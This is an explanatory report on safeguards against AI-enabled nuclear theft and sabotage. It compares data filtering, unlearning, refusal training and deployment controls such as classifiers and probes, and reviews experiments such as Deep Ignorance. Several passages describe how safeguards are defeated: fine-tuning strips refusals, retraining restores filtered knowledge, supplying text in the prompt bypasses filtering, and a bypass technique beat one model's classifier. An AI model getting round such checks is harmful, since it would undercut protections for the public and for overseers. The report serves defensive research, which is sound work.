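# Model-level, system-level and nuclear-security measures against AI-enabled misuse, and which actors can implement each

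## The threat, the three kinds of measure and the organisations involved

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the current state of the art. People use these models to write software, search and summarise large numbers of documents, and work through technical problems. Someone planning a nuclear crime could try to use them for the same tasks. Specialists worry that the models could help people steal nuclear material, sabotage a nuclear facility or learn how to build a nuclear weapon.

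AI developers can hinder misuse by changing the model, and whoever runs the model for users can do so by putting controls around it. The nuclear sector can protect its material, buildings, computers and information, whatever tools an attacker uses.

The British government's National Risk Register for 2026 names insiders (people who abuse the access their jobs give them) and AI-enhanced cyber-attacks among the threats to civil nuclear power plants, as Pashby (2026) reported in *UK’s nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats*. A risk register records what officials think could happen and how bad it would be, so it is not evidence that anyone has attacked a plant with a model's help.

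Much of the debate concerns uplift, which is how much using an AI model increases a person's ability to cause harm compared with the other means they have. A model that repeats what a web search would find in a minute provides almost no uplift, even if the subject is alarming.

### Two routes to harm

One route to misuse is to ask a model how nuclear weapons work and how to make one. Developers find this hard to police because, as Axios noted in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), a person asking about nuclear research may be a legitimate scientist or someone who wants to build a bomb.

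The other route is to gain access to nuclear material in order to steal it, or to a facility's critical systems in order to release radiation. General physics is little help with this. The useful information is about the particular site and the people and equipment that protect it, and is similar to what an attacker would want to know about any other critical infrastructure.

Most specialists think a non-state group would find it harder to get nuclear material than to learn how to build a weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Case Lackner and Kara (2025) argue that such a group probably could not build a modern nuclear weapon but might be able to construct a crude device from information that is already public. It would still need the material, which is mostly held in secured facilities behind armed guards, barriers and cyber defences, so they call access to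 material the "main bottleneck". The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) makes the same judgement and adds that, in contrast to biology and chemistry, it is difficult in the nuclear field to identify specialist knowledge that is harmful by itself, apart from the threat to the infrastructure.

The claim applies only to non-state groups, since a state with its own enrichment plants can make material rather than steal it. It also allows that knowledge matters, because a group that obtained material would still have to build a device, and a capable model might improve its chances. The claim rests on expert judgement. For the possibility of a crude device, Case Lackner and Kara cite a 2006 article by Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier, which long predates today's language models.

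Secrecy is a separate, practical reason to begin with facilities. Research on weapons design soon runs into classified information, and the Frontier Model Forum explains that its experts could avoid this by concentrating on the security of material and facilities. This reason would hold even if material were easy to obtain, so it does not support the claim that obtaining material is the bottleneck.

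Sabotage requires no weapon or theft because the radioactive material is already on the site. The obstacle is getting access to the safety systems that prevent a release. In most cases the operator blocks physical access to these systems and, where they are digital, computer access too. Case Lackner and Kara cite the 1986 Chernobyl accident to show how bad a large release can be, since its radiation effects remain significant nearly 40 years later.

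Both outcomes have formal definitions. For theft, the worst case is the loss of Category I material, the kinds and quantities of nuclear material that international rules protect most strictly. The treaty text in *2005 Amendment To The Convention On The Physical Protection Of Nuclear Material* (Centre for International Law, 2019) sets the thresholds in an annex. Category I begins at 2 kilograms of plutonium, 2 kilograms of uranium-233, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more. The material must also be "unirradiated", meaning that it has not been in a reactor or that its radiation level is at most 1 gray per hour at one metre without shielding. Smaller quantities and less enriched uranium fall into Categories II and III. The treaty does not apply to material kept for military purposes.

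For sabotage, the corresponding term is "unacceptable radiological consequences". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines this in its 2022 glossary as a level of consequences, "established by the State", above which nuclear security measures are warranted. There is no common threshold, so two countries with similar reactors can agree on what counts as Category I but differ over how much damage from sabotage they must guard against. In practice, according to Case Lackner and Kara, the term usually means a release large enough to harm people outside the site's perimeter.

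### The 2025 workshops

The specialists who know these facilities and the engineers who build frontier models had little contact before 2025. In the second half of that year, two organisations tried to bring them together. One was the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a non-governmental organisation founded in 2010 by the Austrian foreign ministry and an American research centre. The other was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI companies.

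They held two virtual meetings, in July and October 2025, with representatives of the AI industry and international nuclear security experts, and also consulted experts from both fields individually and in groups. A half-day meeting and a panel discussion followed in Vienna on 2 December, under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not attribute it to anyone. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (VCDNP, 2025) names the panel's speakers, who came from the Forum, the IAEA, INTERPOL and the Austrian Institute of Technology. Case Lackner and Kara identify the participants in the virtual meetings only by profession, so when they write that something "was generally agreed", a reader cannot tell how many people agreed or from which countries.

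The meetings and consultations took up three questions:

- Which capabilities of frontier models would give the most uplift to someone planning a theft of nuclear material or a high-consequence sabotage?
- What does a risk assessment of frontier AI need in the nuclear field that it does not need in neighbouring fields such as cybersecurity?
- Which measures, "model-level, system-level or nuclear security", would address the risks most effectively, and which communities could implement them?

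Case Lackner and Kara considered only attacks with very high consequences, and mainly general-purpose generative models, including those that can work with images or carry out a series of steps on their own as agents. They left out attacks on AI that a nuclear facility itself uses. They also left out high-activity radioactive materials held at other kinds of facility, though they note that the same concern applies there. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* is broader, covering radiological as well as nuclear threats. The Forum publishes the workstream's results only after experts have reviewed them for dangerous content.

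Because weapons design was set aside, the workshops' findings about which measures work concern only theft and sabotage. The best-known AI safeguard in the nuclear field, a system that Anthropic built with the US government to detect dangerous nuclear conversations, was a response to worries about weapons knowledge. Its success would be little evidence of how well AI companies can protect facilities, and they might be able to help with weapons questions even if they can do little for facilities.

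The Frontier Model Forum funded the workshop series, and Kara appeared on the December panel as the Forum's AI safety manager. Case Lackner is a former senior nuclear security officer at the IAEA. They present the report as independent research and the views as their own. They conclude that most of the responsibility will fall on the nuclear security community. That conclusion is convenient for the companies in the Forum, so it has to be judged on the argument for it.

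### The three kinds of measure

An AI safeguard is any measure that an AI developer or deployer takes against misuse. A deployer is whoever makes a model available to users. Two of the three kinds of measure in the workshops' last question are AI safeguards.

A model-level safeguard changes the model itself, through its training data or the training process. For example, a developer can remove documents about weapons development from the data before training, or train the model to refuse certain requests.

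A system-level control is placed around a deployed model. It may be a classifier, another form of monitoring, or a limit on who may use the model. A classifier automatically labels content, here as concerning or benign. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the classifier the company built with the US government already runs on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model.

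Model-level and system-level measures can look the same to a user, since a trained refusal and a classifier's block both end in no answer. The difference shows when the model runs outside the developer's servers. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run or alter it without the developer's involvement. The download includes whatever the training put into the model, but not the monitoring on the developer's servers.

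A nuclear security measure is a physical, cyber, personnel or information measure that protects nuclear material and facilities from theft and sabotage. For example, the treaty annexes set requirements for material stored during international transport. Category III material must be in an area with controlled access. Category II material needs constant surveillance and a physical barrier with few entrances. For Category I material, only people who have passed a trustworthiness check may enter, and the guards must be in close contact with response forces.

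These tiered requirements illustrate the graded approach, the principle that protection should be strictest where the consequences of an attack would be worst. A second principle, defence in depth, calls for several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure lets an attacker succeed. Both are among the treaty's "Fundamental Principles", which its parties undertake to apply as far as reasonable and practicable. There are 136 parties, according to the OECD NEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, and the amendment has been in force since May 2016. Under the treaty, states should also base protection on a current evaluation of the threat. Many do this through a design basis threat, a description of the adversary that a facility must be able to defend against.

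The kind of measure depends on who acts and where, not on the effect. If a sensitive document about a facility is on the public web, a developer could filter it out of the training data, which would be a model-level safeguard. A regulator could take it offline, which would be a nuclear security measure. Either way, the next model trained may contain less information about that facility, but only the regulator's action also keeps the document from human readers and from models that search the web.

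### Two meanings of "safeguards"

Nuclear specialists use the word "safeguards" for something different. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes them as technical measures the agency uses to verify that a state is not misusing its nuclear facilities or diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. They address the risk that a government might seek weapons. Nuclear security protects against theft and sabotage, and a state's own authorities are responsible for it.

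AI companies use "safeguards" to mean their defences against misuse of their models. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* is about detecting dangerous conversations, but an IAEA inspector might expect a text with that title to be about verification. The Frontier Model Forum uses the word in a third sense when it writes of "safeguards at nuclear facilities" in a passage about physical and cyber security. The panellists in December 2025 asked for a common lexicon, and "safeguards" would be a good word to start with. Writing "AI safeguard" in full avoids most of the confusion.

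### How the division compares with others

Other groups sort the same measures differently. The Frontier Model Forum's technical report *Frontier Mitigations* (June 2025) has five types. "Capability limitation" aims to keep dangerous knowledge or abilities out of the model, while "behavioral alignment" trains the model not to use them on request. "Detection and intervention" covers classifiers and the responses to what they find. "Access control" governs who can use which capabilities. "Supporting ecosystem mitigations" are information and tools that developers give to governments and others for their own defences.

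*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, maps five practices onto three levels: model, deployment and governance. Kara also co-wrote it, so its similarity to the workshops' scheme is not wholly independent confirmation.

| Workshops' division | Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 | GovAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
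| Model-level safeguards | Capability limitation; behavioral alignment | Model level: filtering of training data; post-training techniques |
| System-level controls | Detection and intervention; access control | Deployment level: monitoring; access control |
| Nuclear security measures | No equivalent; supporting ecosystem mitigations come nearest | No equivalent |
| No equivalent | Capability assessments, which come before the choice of mitigations | Governance level: pre-deployment evaluations |

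The upper two rows match closely. Evidence about data filtering or classifiers from one scheme can therefore move to another without much translation.

Below that level, the schemes differ. Pre-deployment evaluations test what a model can do before its release, and help a developer decide whether to release it, on what conditions and with which AI safeguards. The workshops asked about barriers, and these tests do not stop an attacker by themselves, so the workshops' division leaves them out. The other two schemes leave out nuclear security measures because both were written about what AI developers do, across biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Even the ecosystem type in the Forum's list consists of work by developers. An AI company can warn a nuclear operator about a new capability, but it cannot hire guards for the operator's facility.

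"Ecosystem" has different meanings in this literature. In its nuclear update of January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum uses "ecosystem level" for stronger information security that limits the sensitive public information available to models, which is a nuclear security measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses three categories, two of which are safer models and controls during deployment, but its third, "ecosystem monitoring", refers to measures such as tracing where content came from and detecting AI-generated material. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum describes "societal-level measures" as a complement to technical safeguards. These are the closest parallel to nuclear security in the workshops' division.

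### The organisations

- AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, choose the training data, train the models and usually run them for customers as well.
- Hosting companies run models on their own computers and sell access to them, including open-weight models that someone else trained.
- An operator is the organisation licensed to run a nuclear facility, and under the treaty's principles it should carry the "prime responsibility" for physical protection there.
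- A nuclear regulator is the national authority that sets and enforces security requirements for operators; the treaty's principles call for its independence from any body that promotes nuclear energy.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), Anthropic's partner in building the classifier, is a semi-autonomous agency of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons stockpile, as the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) describes it.
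- AI security institutes are government bodies that test frontier models and examine developers' AI safeguards; Britain's AI Security Institute publishes results of both kinds in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.
- The IAEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, issues guidance on nuclear security and carries out safeguards inspections, but responsibility for physical protection within a country "rests entirely with that State".

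## The case for safeguards inside the model

A safeguard built into a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, is part of every copy of the model, even a stolen one, while monitoring stays on the developer's servers. People who want most of the effort to go into the model itself therefore argue that a model that lacks dangerous knowledge, or reliably declines to use it, gives some protection wherever it runs.

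O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model in *Deep Ignorance*. They come from EleutherAI, which trains and releases open-weight models, from Britain's AI Security Institute and from the University of Oxford. Nobody can recall the copies of a model once its parameters are public, so any protection has to be inside the model when it is released. EleutherAI's shorter account of the work, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, argues that a model that has not learned how to make a bomb is unlikely to help someone make one, even if it never refuses a question.

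The argument also has some force for closed models. People can sometimes fool a safeguard that works by recognising bad requests, but withholding knowledge from the model does not depend on recognising them. A model that lacks the answer to a nuclear question does not need to distinguish a scientist from a would-be bomb-maker, though the scientist goes without the answer too. O'Brien and colleagues add that if determined retraining fails to bring out a capability, this is strong evidence that the model never had it. A refusal is much weaker evidence, because the model may still have the knowledge.

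Some researchers at Anthropic also prefer to act early. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from the pretraining data because removing it after training had proved difficult.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) support the view that models should refuse harmful requests. They count training models to do so among the "tame" technical problems, which have clear boundaries and tests of success. They see getting countries to coordinate and giving AI deployers a reason to prevent misuse as harder problems. They also want companies to detect malicious use, a safeguard that operates outside the model. O'Brien and colleagues call filtering a "promising layer of defense", so neither group would rely on the model alone.

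### How filtering, unlearning and refusal training work

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of text. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on much smaller sets of examples, so that it follows instructions and behaves acceptably. Anyone who holds the model's parameters can also fine-tune it.

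Data filtering removes dangerous text before pretraining. The developer decides what counts as dangerous and builds a tool to find it, which may be a list of telltale terms, a classifier, or one followed by the other. The tool scores every document, and the developer drops those above a chosen threshold, often replacing them with harmless text to keep the amount of training text the same. A lower threshold removes more dangerous text but also more harmless text. The developer then pretrains the model as usual, and the model does not learn what it would have learned from the missing documents. Only the organisation that pretrains the model can filter the data this way. If it later finds that the filter missed something, it has to train again from the beginning or use another method.

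Unlearning modifies a model that has already been trained. A common version, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), changes the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. The developer collects text on the unwanted subject and text on subjects the model should retain. Fine-tuning then pushes the activations for the unwanted text towards a random pattern and keeps the others close to their original values. Circuit breaking is a similar method that pushes the activations for unwanted text away from their original direction.

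A developer can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model at any time after pretraining, and so can a hosting company or anyone else who adapts an open-weight model. This costs far less than a new training run, but much of the knowledge seems to stay in the parameters. The Frontier Model Forum notes that fine-tuning on a small dataset may restore it, and that the model may also reconstruct it from related knowledge that remains.

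Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model but changes what the model does with it. The developer writes examples of dangerous requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers, then fine-tunes the model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning usually follows. People compare the model's answers, or another AI system grades them against written principles, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Refusal training also happens after pretraining, and both the developer and later fine-tuners can do it. It is quick to update when someone finds a gap. Too much of it makes the model refuse legitimate questions, for example about medicine.

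### The *Deep Ignorance* experiments

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, varying only the data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more instructional and specialised text. The researchers wanted to keep the models from learning "biothreat proxy knowledge", which is harmless in itself but close to what a maker of biological weapons would need. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test written by specialists.

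Another language model compiled the filter's list of about 6,000 terms from 24,453 scientific papers that came with the test. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, over 90 per cent of the total, went straight into the training data. In the stronger version of the filter, the researchers dropped all the others, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase and 9.36 per cent in the final phase. In the weaker version, a small classifier re-examined the suspect documents of the final phase, which cut the share removed in that phase to 4.96 per cent. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

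Multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's knowledge. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, while random guessing would score 25 per cent. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also prepared a version with 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the choices side by side.

The unfiltered model scored about 50 per cent on the standard test. The filtered models scored much lower on the stricter multiple-choice version, and no better than chance when they could not compare the choices. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension stayed about the same, although EleutherAI reports that the stronger filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. On these tests, filtering had no clear advantage over circuit breaking, which worked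 about as well overall when applied to the unfiltered model, and somewhat better on the multiple-choice questions.

The filtered models withstood retraining better than the circuit-broken one. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 305 million tokens of the biology papers that the test's questions came from, for up to 10,000 steps. All the models improved, but the filtered ones still scored noticeably below the ordinary unfiltered model, while the circuit-broken one matched it after a little retraining. The circuit-broken model also lost its protection when fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia text, so a well-meaning user could remove it by accident. Fine-tuning on the same text did not change the filtered models' scores. By the researchers' comparison, filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as earlier methods applied after pretraining.

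The researchers also had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information and added the results to the training data, expecting this to make the models harder to retrain. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false papers attuned the models to biology in general and helped them guess answers.

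EleutherAI calls the result "tamper resistance" rather than "robustness" because it does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited retraining on good data. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not very much. Someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable text would be harder to get, and note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create. It is not known how much good text an attacker would need.

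The models were also weak for their size, handled only text and had not been trained to follow instructions. Multiple-choice questions measure recall of facts and provide little evidence of whether a model could guide someone through a long practical task.

### Developers' studies and later results

Chen and colleagues' study is valuable because it comes from a frontier developer. They used a small classifier to score documents for harmful CBRN content, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions from WMDP from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. They describe this as a 33 per cent reduction because they count only the score above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on general knowledge, natural science, code and prose did not drop significantly.

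The filtered model therefore kept two thirds of the harmful knowledge that the test could detect. The study shows that a developer can remove some dangerous knowledge cheaply, but the unfiltered model scored not far above chance, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a model that knows a great deal. The study also suggests that a filter's performance on synthetic documents may not carry over to real training data. A larger model prompted to act as a classifier did best on synthetic documents, but when Chen and colleagues added it as a second stage on the real data, the filter stopped working and scores on harmful knowledge rose slightly.

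Filtering whole documents is imprecise because a textbook may contain one sensitive paragraph and be otherwise harmless. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the related subject to preserve. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The effect grew with model size, and performance on biology fell only slightly.

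They also tested the common worry that a model must know a subject to refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, the model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and answered ordinary questions normally. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models could recognise medicine as a whole but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out all of nuclear science might have similar trouble getting the model to discuss reactor safety but decline to discuss weapons.

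*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) supplements filtering with extra training steps. Glarou and Jaggi filtered out the most medical fifth of their training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers it took to retrain each model until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

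| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

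At the largest model size, suppression multiplied the retraining needed by about 20. It had almost no effect on general text but did more damage to biology, the closest subject. When Glarou and Jaggi kept retraining well past the point in the table, the suppressed model did as well as the token-filtered one on medical questions, so the extra protection only delays relearning.

The column for document filtering seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*. Training on about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, undid the filtering in the largest model, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found that 305 million tokens were not enough. The most likely explanation is that the first study tested how well models predict medical papers, while *Deep Ignorance* tested how well they answer specialist questions. Predicting papers depends partly on style and vocabulary, which a model learns quickly, but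 answering questions requires facts. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also trained on far more text, which gave the unfiltered one a larger lead. A claim that a filtered model "resists retraining" therefore means little unless it specifies the test used.

### What carries over to nuclear matters

Most of this evidence concerns biology, medicine or chemistry. Chen and colleagues' filter covered nuclear weapons in principle, but WMDP has questions only on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so it cannot measure whether the filter removed any nuclear knowledge.

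Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) provide the closest thing to direct evidence in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added a small module to the model for each of four specialised subjects: nuclear physics, virology, cybersecurity and an uncommon programming language. During pretraining, nuclear papers always updated the nuclear module but updated the main model only about half the time, so much of the specialised knowledge collected in the module. Switching the module off after training removes that knowledge.

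They measured success with a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to predict text on the removed subject as well as the modified model did. A ratio of 1 means nothing is missing, and a low ratio means the removal worked. With 800 million parameters, the modular model came close to matching five separately filtered models with a fifth of the training compute. The gap between filtered and ordinary models on the removed subjects widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Retraining on about half a million tokens per subject mostly reversed the effect of a rival unlearning method, but it restored much less of the removed knowledge in the modular and filtered models.

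This suggests that a developer can separate nuclear physics from general knowledge. But Roland and colleagues averaged their main results over the removed subjects, so the separation may have worked better or worse for nuclear physics than for the others. Their nuclear physics data also came from open research, largely from the US Department of Energy's public repository. A filter for weapons knowledge would have to make finer distinctions within that literature.

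Some earlier researchers had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is well suited to precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but poorly suited to general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply.

Technical detail about nuclear weapons is fairly well suited to filtering from training data because it is precise and rare, and the most sensitive part is classified and should not be in the data at all. Classification also limits what a filter can achieve, because much of the remaining open material is ordinary physics and engineering.

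Filtering training data is poorly suited to preventing theft and sabotage. Someone planning either would want help with finding and combining information about one site, planning, and perhaps software. These are general skills that a model learns from millions of harmless documents, and no developer could filter them out and still have a useful product. A developer could filter out particular documents about a facility if someone identified them.

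*Deep Ignorance* depended on thousands of papers that specialists had already sorted and on a public test to measure the result. Building the nuclear equivalents would take people who know which information is sensitive, and a detailed public test might itself reveal what to look for.

### Nuclear knowledge has many legitimate uses

Reactor operators, hospital physicists, inspectors and students all need nuclear science, and some of what they need would also be useful to a weapon-maker. The Frontier Model Forum, writing about dual-use content in general, says that removing all of it would make a model far less useful in science, medicine and security. It adds that the model may still combine individually harmless facts into something dangerous.

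Supporters of filtering reply that the damage has been small wherever anyone has measured it. EleutherAI found that dropping about a tenth of the documents made little difference to most test results, and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. Token filtering reduces the damage further. Roland and colleagues would avoid the problem by switching the nuclear module on for approved users and off for everyone else. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest the simpler method of filtering the training data and letting trusted users' models consult a separate database of the removed material.

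The reply is convincing for people whose work is far from the removed subject. For neighbouring subjects the evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in natural science at the threshold they chose, but natural science lost the most when they filtered too aggressively. Rathi and Radford removed medicine, as did Glarou and Jaggi, and in both studies biology lost more than unrelated subjects did. Reactor physics and radiation safety are the neighbours of nuclear weapons, and none of these studies measured how much a nuclear filter would weaken a model in those subjects.

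Labelling errors make it harder to separate sensitive knowledge from harmless knowledge. Words such as "enrichment" and "core" appear in many harmless documents, and a classifier will miss some sensitive documents that avoid the obvious terms. When Roland and colleagues left half of their training text unlabelled, ordinary filtering gave a compute ratio of 0.85 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.60 for the modular model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a related method that confined biology to a removable set of parameters in a model trained on Wikipedia. In both cases, the unlabelled or mislabelled documents still tended to update the removable part of the model.

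### A model can get the missing knowledge from outside

A filtered model can still use facts supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summaries, but came near the unfiltered model when the relevant summary was in the prompt. Many current models can search the web, so they can often retrieve such text without the user supplying it.

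O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can reach the information through a search tool could also read it without the model, so the model adds little. This is fair when the answer is in one place and easy to understand. It is less persuasive when the work lies in reading hundreds of documents and putting the pieces together, which current models do well and an attacker would plausibly want done. Information about a particular facility has to be pieced together in this way, and much of it was never in the model's memory. For theft and sabotage, I give this objection more weight than any other.

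Training after pretraining can provide some of the protection that filtering doesn't. In the same test, models with circuit breaking mostly failed to answer even when the prompt included the summary, and combining circuit breaking with filtering protected models better overall than either alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

A sceptic can also reasonably argue that filtering the training data adds little for a closed model. The developer already needs refusal training or monitoring to stop the model from using dangerous text that it finds, and if those work, they should also stop it from using what it remembers. Filtering is then a second layer in case the others fail. The argument does not apply to an open-weight model on a private computer, where no one is monitoring and the user can undo the refusal training.

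### Refusal training does not survive in open-weight models

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that current safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo this training. For a model whose parameters are public, refusal training therefore reduces casual misuse and accidents but does little to stop someone with modest technical skill.

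Defenders of model-level safeguards mostly accept this, and see it as the reason to filter training data. Restoring filtered knowledge is harder than removing refusals, because an attacker has to find the knowledge and teach it to the model rather than only change the model's behaviour. Filtering may suit the nuclear field well, because the most sensitive text is hard to obtain, and a group that had collected enough of it to retrain a model would already have much of what the model could tell it. The benefit is again greatest for weapons knowledge. Filtering does not remove the general skills that would help with an attack on a facility, and those remain in the model after someone has stripped out its refusals.

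### Developers who add no AI safeguards

All of these methods depend on developers choosing to use them, and some do. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered harmful content from the pretraining data of its open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". EleutherAI complains that developers who report filtering do not say how they did it, how much they removed or what difference it made. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that the large companies could certainly do such work, "and who knows if they do it". She attributed the secrecy to competition and fear of copyright claims.

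Less is known about other developers of open models. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, O'Brien wrote that he had not seen much from them about data filtering. They may filter data without saying so, but outsiders cannot rely on safeguards that developers have not described.

How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues estimated, using sources from 2024, that they were six to twelve months behind closed ones. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and are still some months behind the leading models. So if a leading developer decides that a capability is dangerous enough to need AI safeguards, an open-weight model with a similar capability is likely to follow within months. If its developer adds no protection, anyone can download the model and keep it, whatever protections the leading developers have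 added to their own.

An attacker needs only one sufficiently capable unprotected model, so careful filtering by most developers does not make up for one that does not filter. Filtering still reduces the number of such models and can delay the first one, which helps most if others use the time to prepare. The problems Hendrycks and colleagues consider harder, coordination between countries and incentives for companies, matter here because the technical methods give a reluctant developer no reason to adopt them. Filtering takes little computation, but it requires expert effort and may weaken a model in subjects that some customers want, and customers who benefit from unfiltered models will not complain about the lack of filtering.

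## The case for controls on the deployed system

The case for system-level controls rests largely on information that the company running a model has and safeguards inside the model lack. A reactor engineer and someone planning sabotage could ask a model the same question about emergency cooling. The answer would be routine for the engineer but might help the saboteur. A safeguard inside the model has only the text of the conversation, so it treats the two alike. The company also knows which account sent the question, what else that account has asked, and often who pays for it.

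Some evidence of misuse builds up only over time. Someone studying a facility might ask dozens of questions over several weeks, none of them alarming alone. A trained refusal depends on the current conversation, but the company running the model can compare conversations and notice the pattern across them.

System-level controls are also quicker to repair. Fixing a gap in a data filter requires retraining the model, but a developer can replace a classifier without retraining it. Anthropic publicly released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. A technique for bypassing the model's safeguards then prompted the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model was available again by 1 July, with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The figure does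 not cover other techniques.

Simpler changes can take days. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic had planned to alter some requests about building frontier models without telling the user. Within 48 hours of the first complaints, it had switched to an intervention that users could see.

Most large developers accept at least part of this reasoning. The evaluation group METR compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed deployment measures, including limits on access, among the common elements.

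### What happens to one request

Suppose the question about emergency cooling comes from an ordinary paid account. The system first checks which capabilities the account may use, since these vary by customer. An input classifier then scores the question. If the score is above a set threshold, the system blocks the request before the model writes anything.

Otherwise the model begins to answer, and other checks run while it writes. An output classifier scores the text after every token or small batch of tokens. A probe scores the model's internal activations for signs of dangerous content. If either score rises too high, the system stops the answer. The surrounding software has to work too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which an error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which at first made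 it look as if the classifier had been defeated.

A blocked request can still get an answer. Anthropic's Fable models pass many of these requests to a less capable Opus model to answer.

A question about emergency cooling should normally get through all of this. If the company keeps the conversation, software can later compare it with others from the same account. Anthropic requires users of its Mythos models to accept 30 days of storage for this purpose by default, according to the product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

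People take over when the automatic checks find something serious. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators get leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. They work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. They then ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the AI safeguards.

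Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The company can ban an account for breaking any of its terms, including the rules on where people may use Claude, so the total is a poor measure of dangerous misuse.

Referring a user to the authorities matters most when the target is a nuclear facility. A banned user can move to another model, but the police can investigate the user and a regulator can warn the facility's operator. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities where it considers this appropriate, so the company decides whether to report unless the law requires it.

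### Prompted classifiers, trained classifiers and probes

A prompted classifier is a general-purpose model with written instructions to judge whether content is dangerous. A trained classifier is a model the developer fine-tuned on examples for that one task. A probe is much simpler. It multiplies each of the guarded model's activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm.

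| | Prompted classifier | Trained classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | Higher than for trained classifiers in Anthropic's 2025 comparison | 23.7 per cent on top of the model's own cost in 2025 | Close to zero |
| Speed | Quick to set up, but needs a large model to run for each check | Can score an answer token by token | Uses values that the model has already computed |
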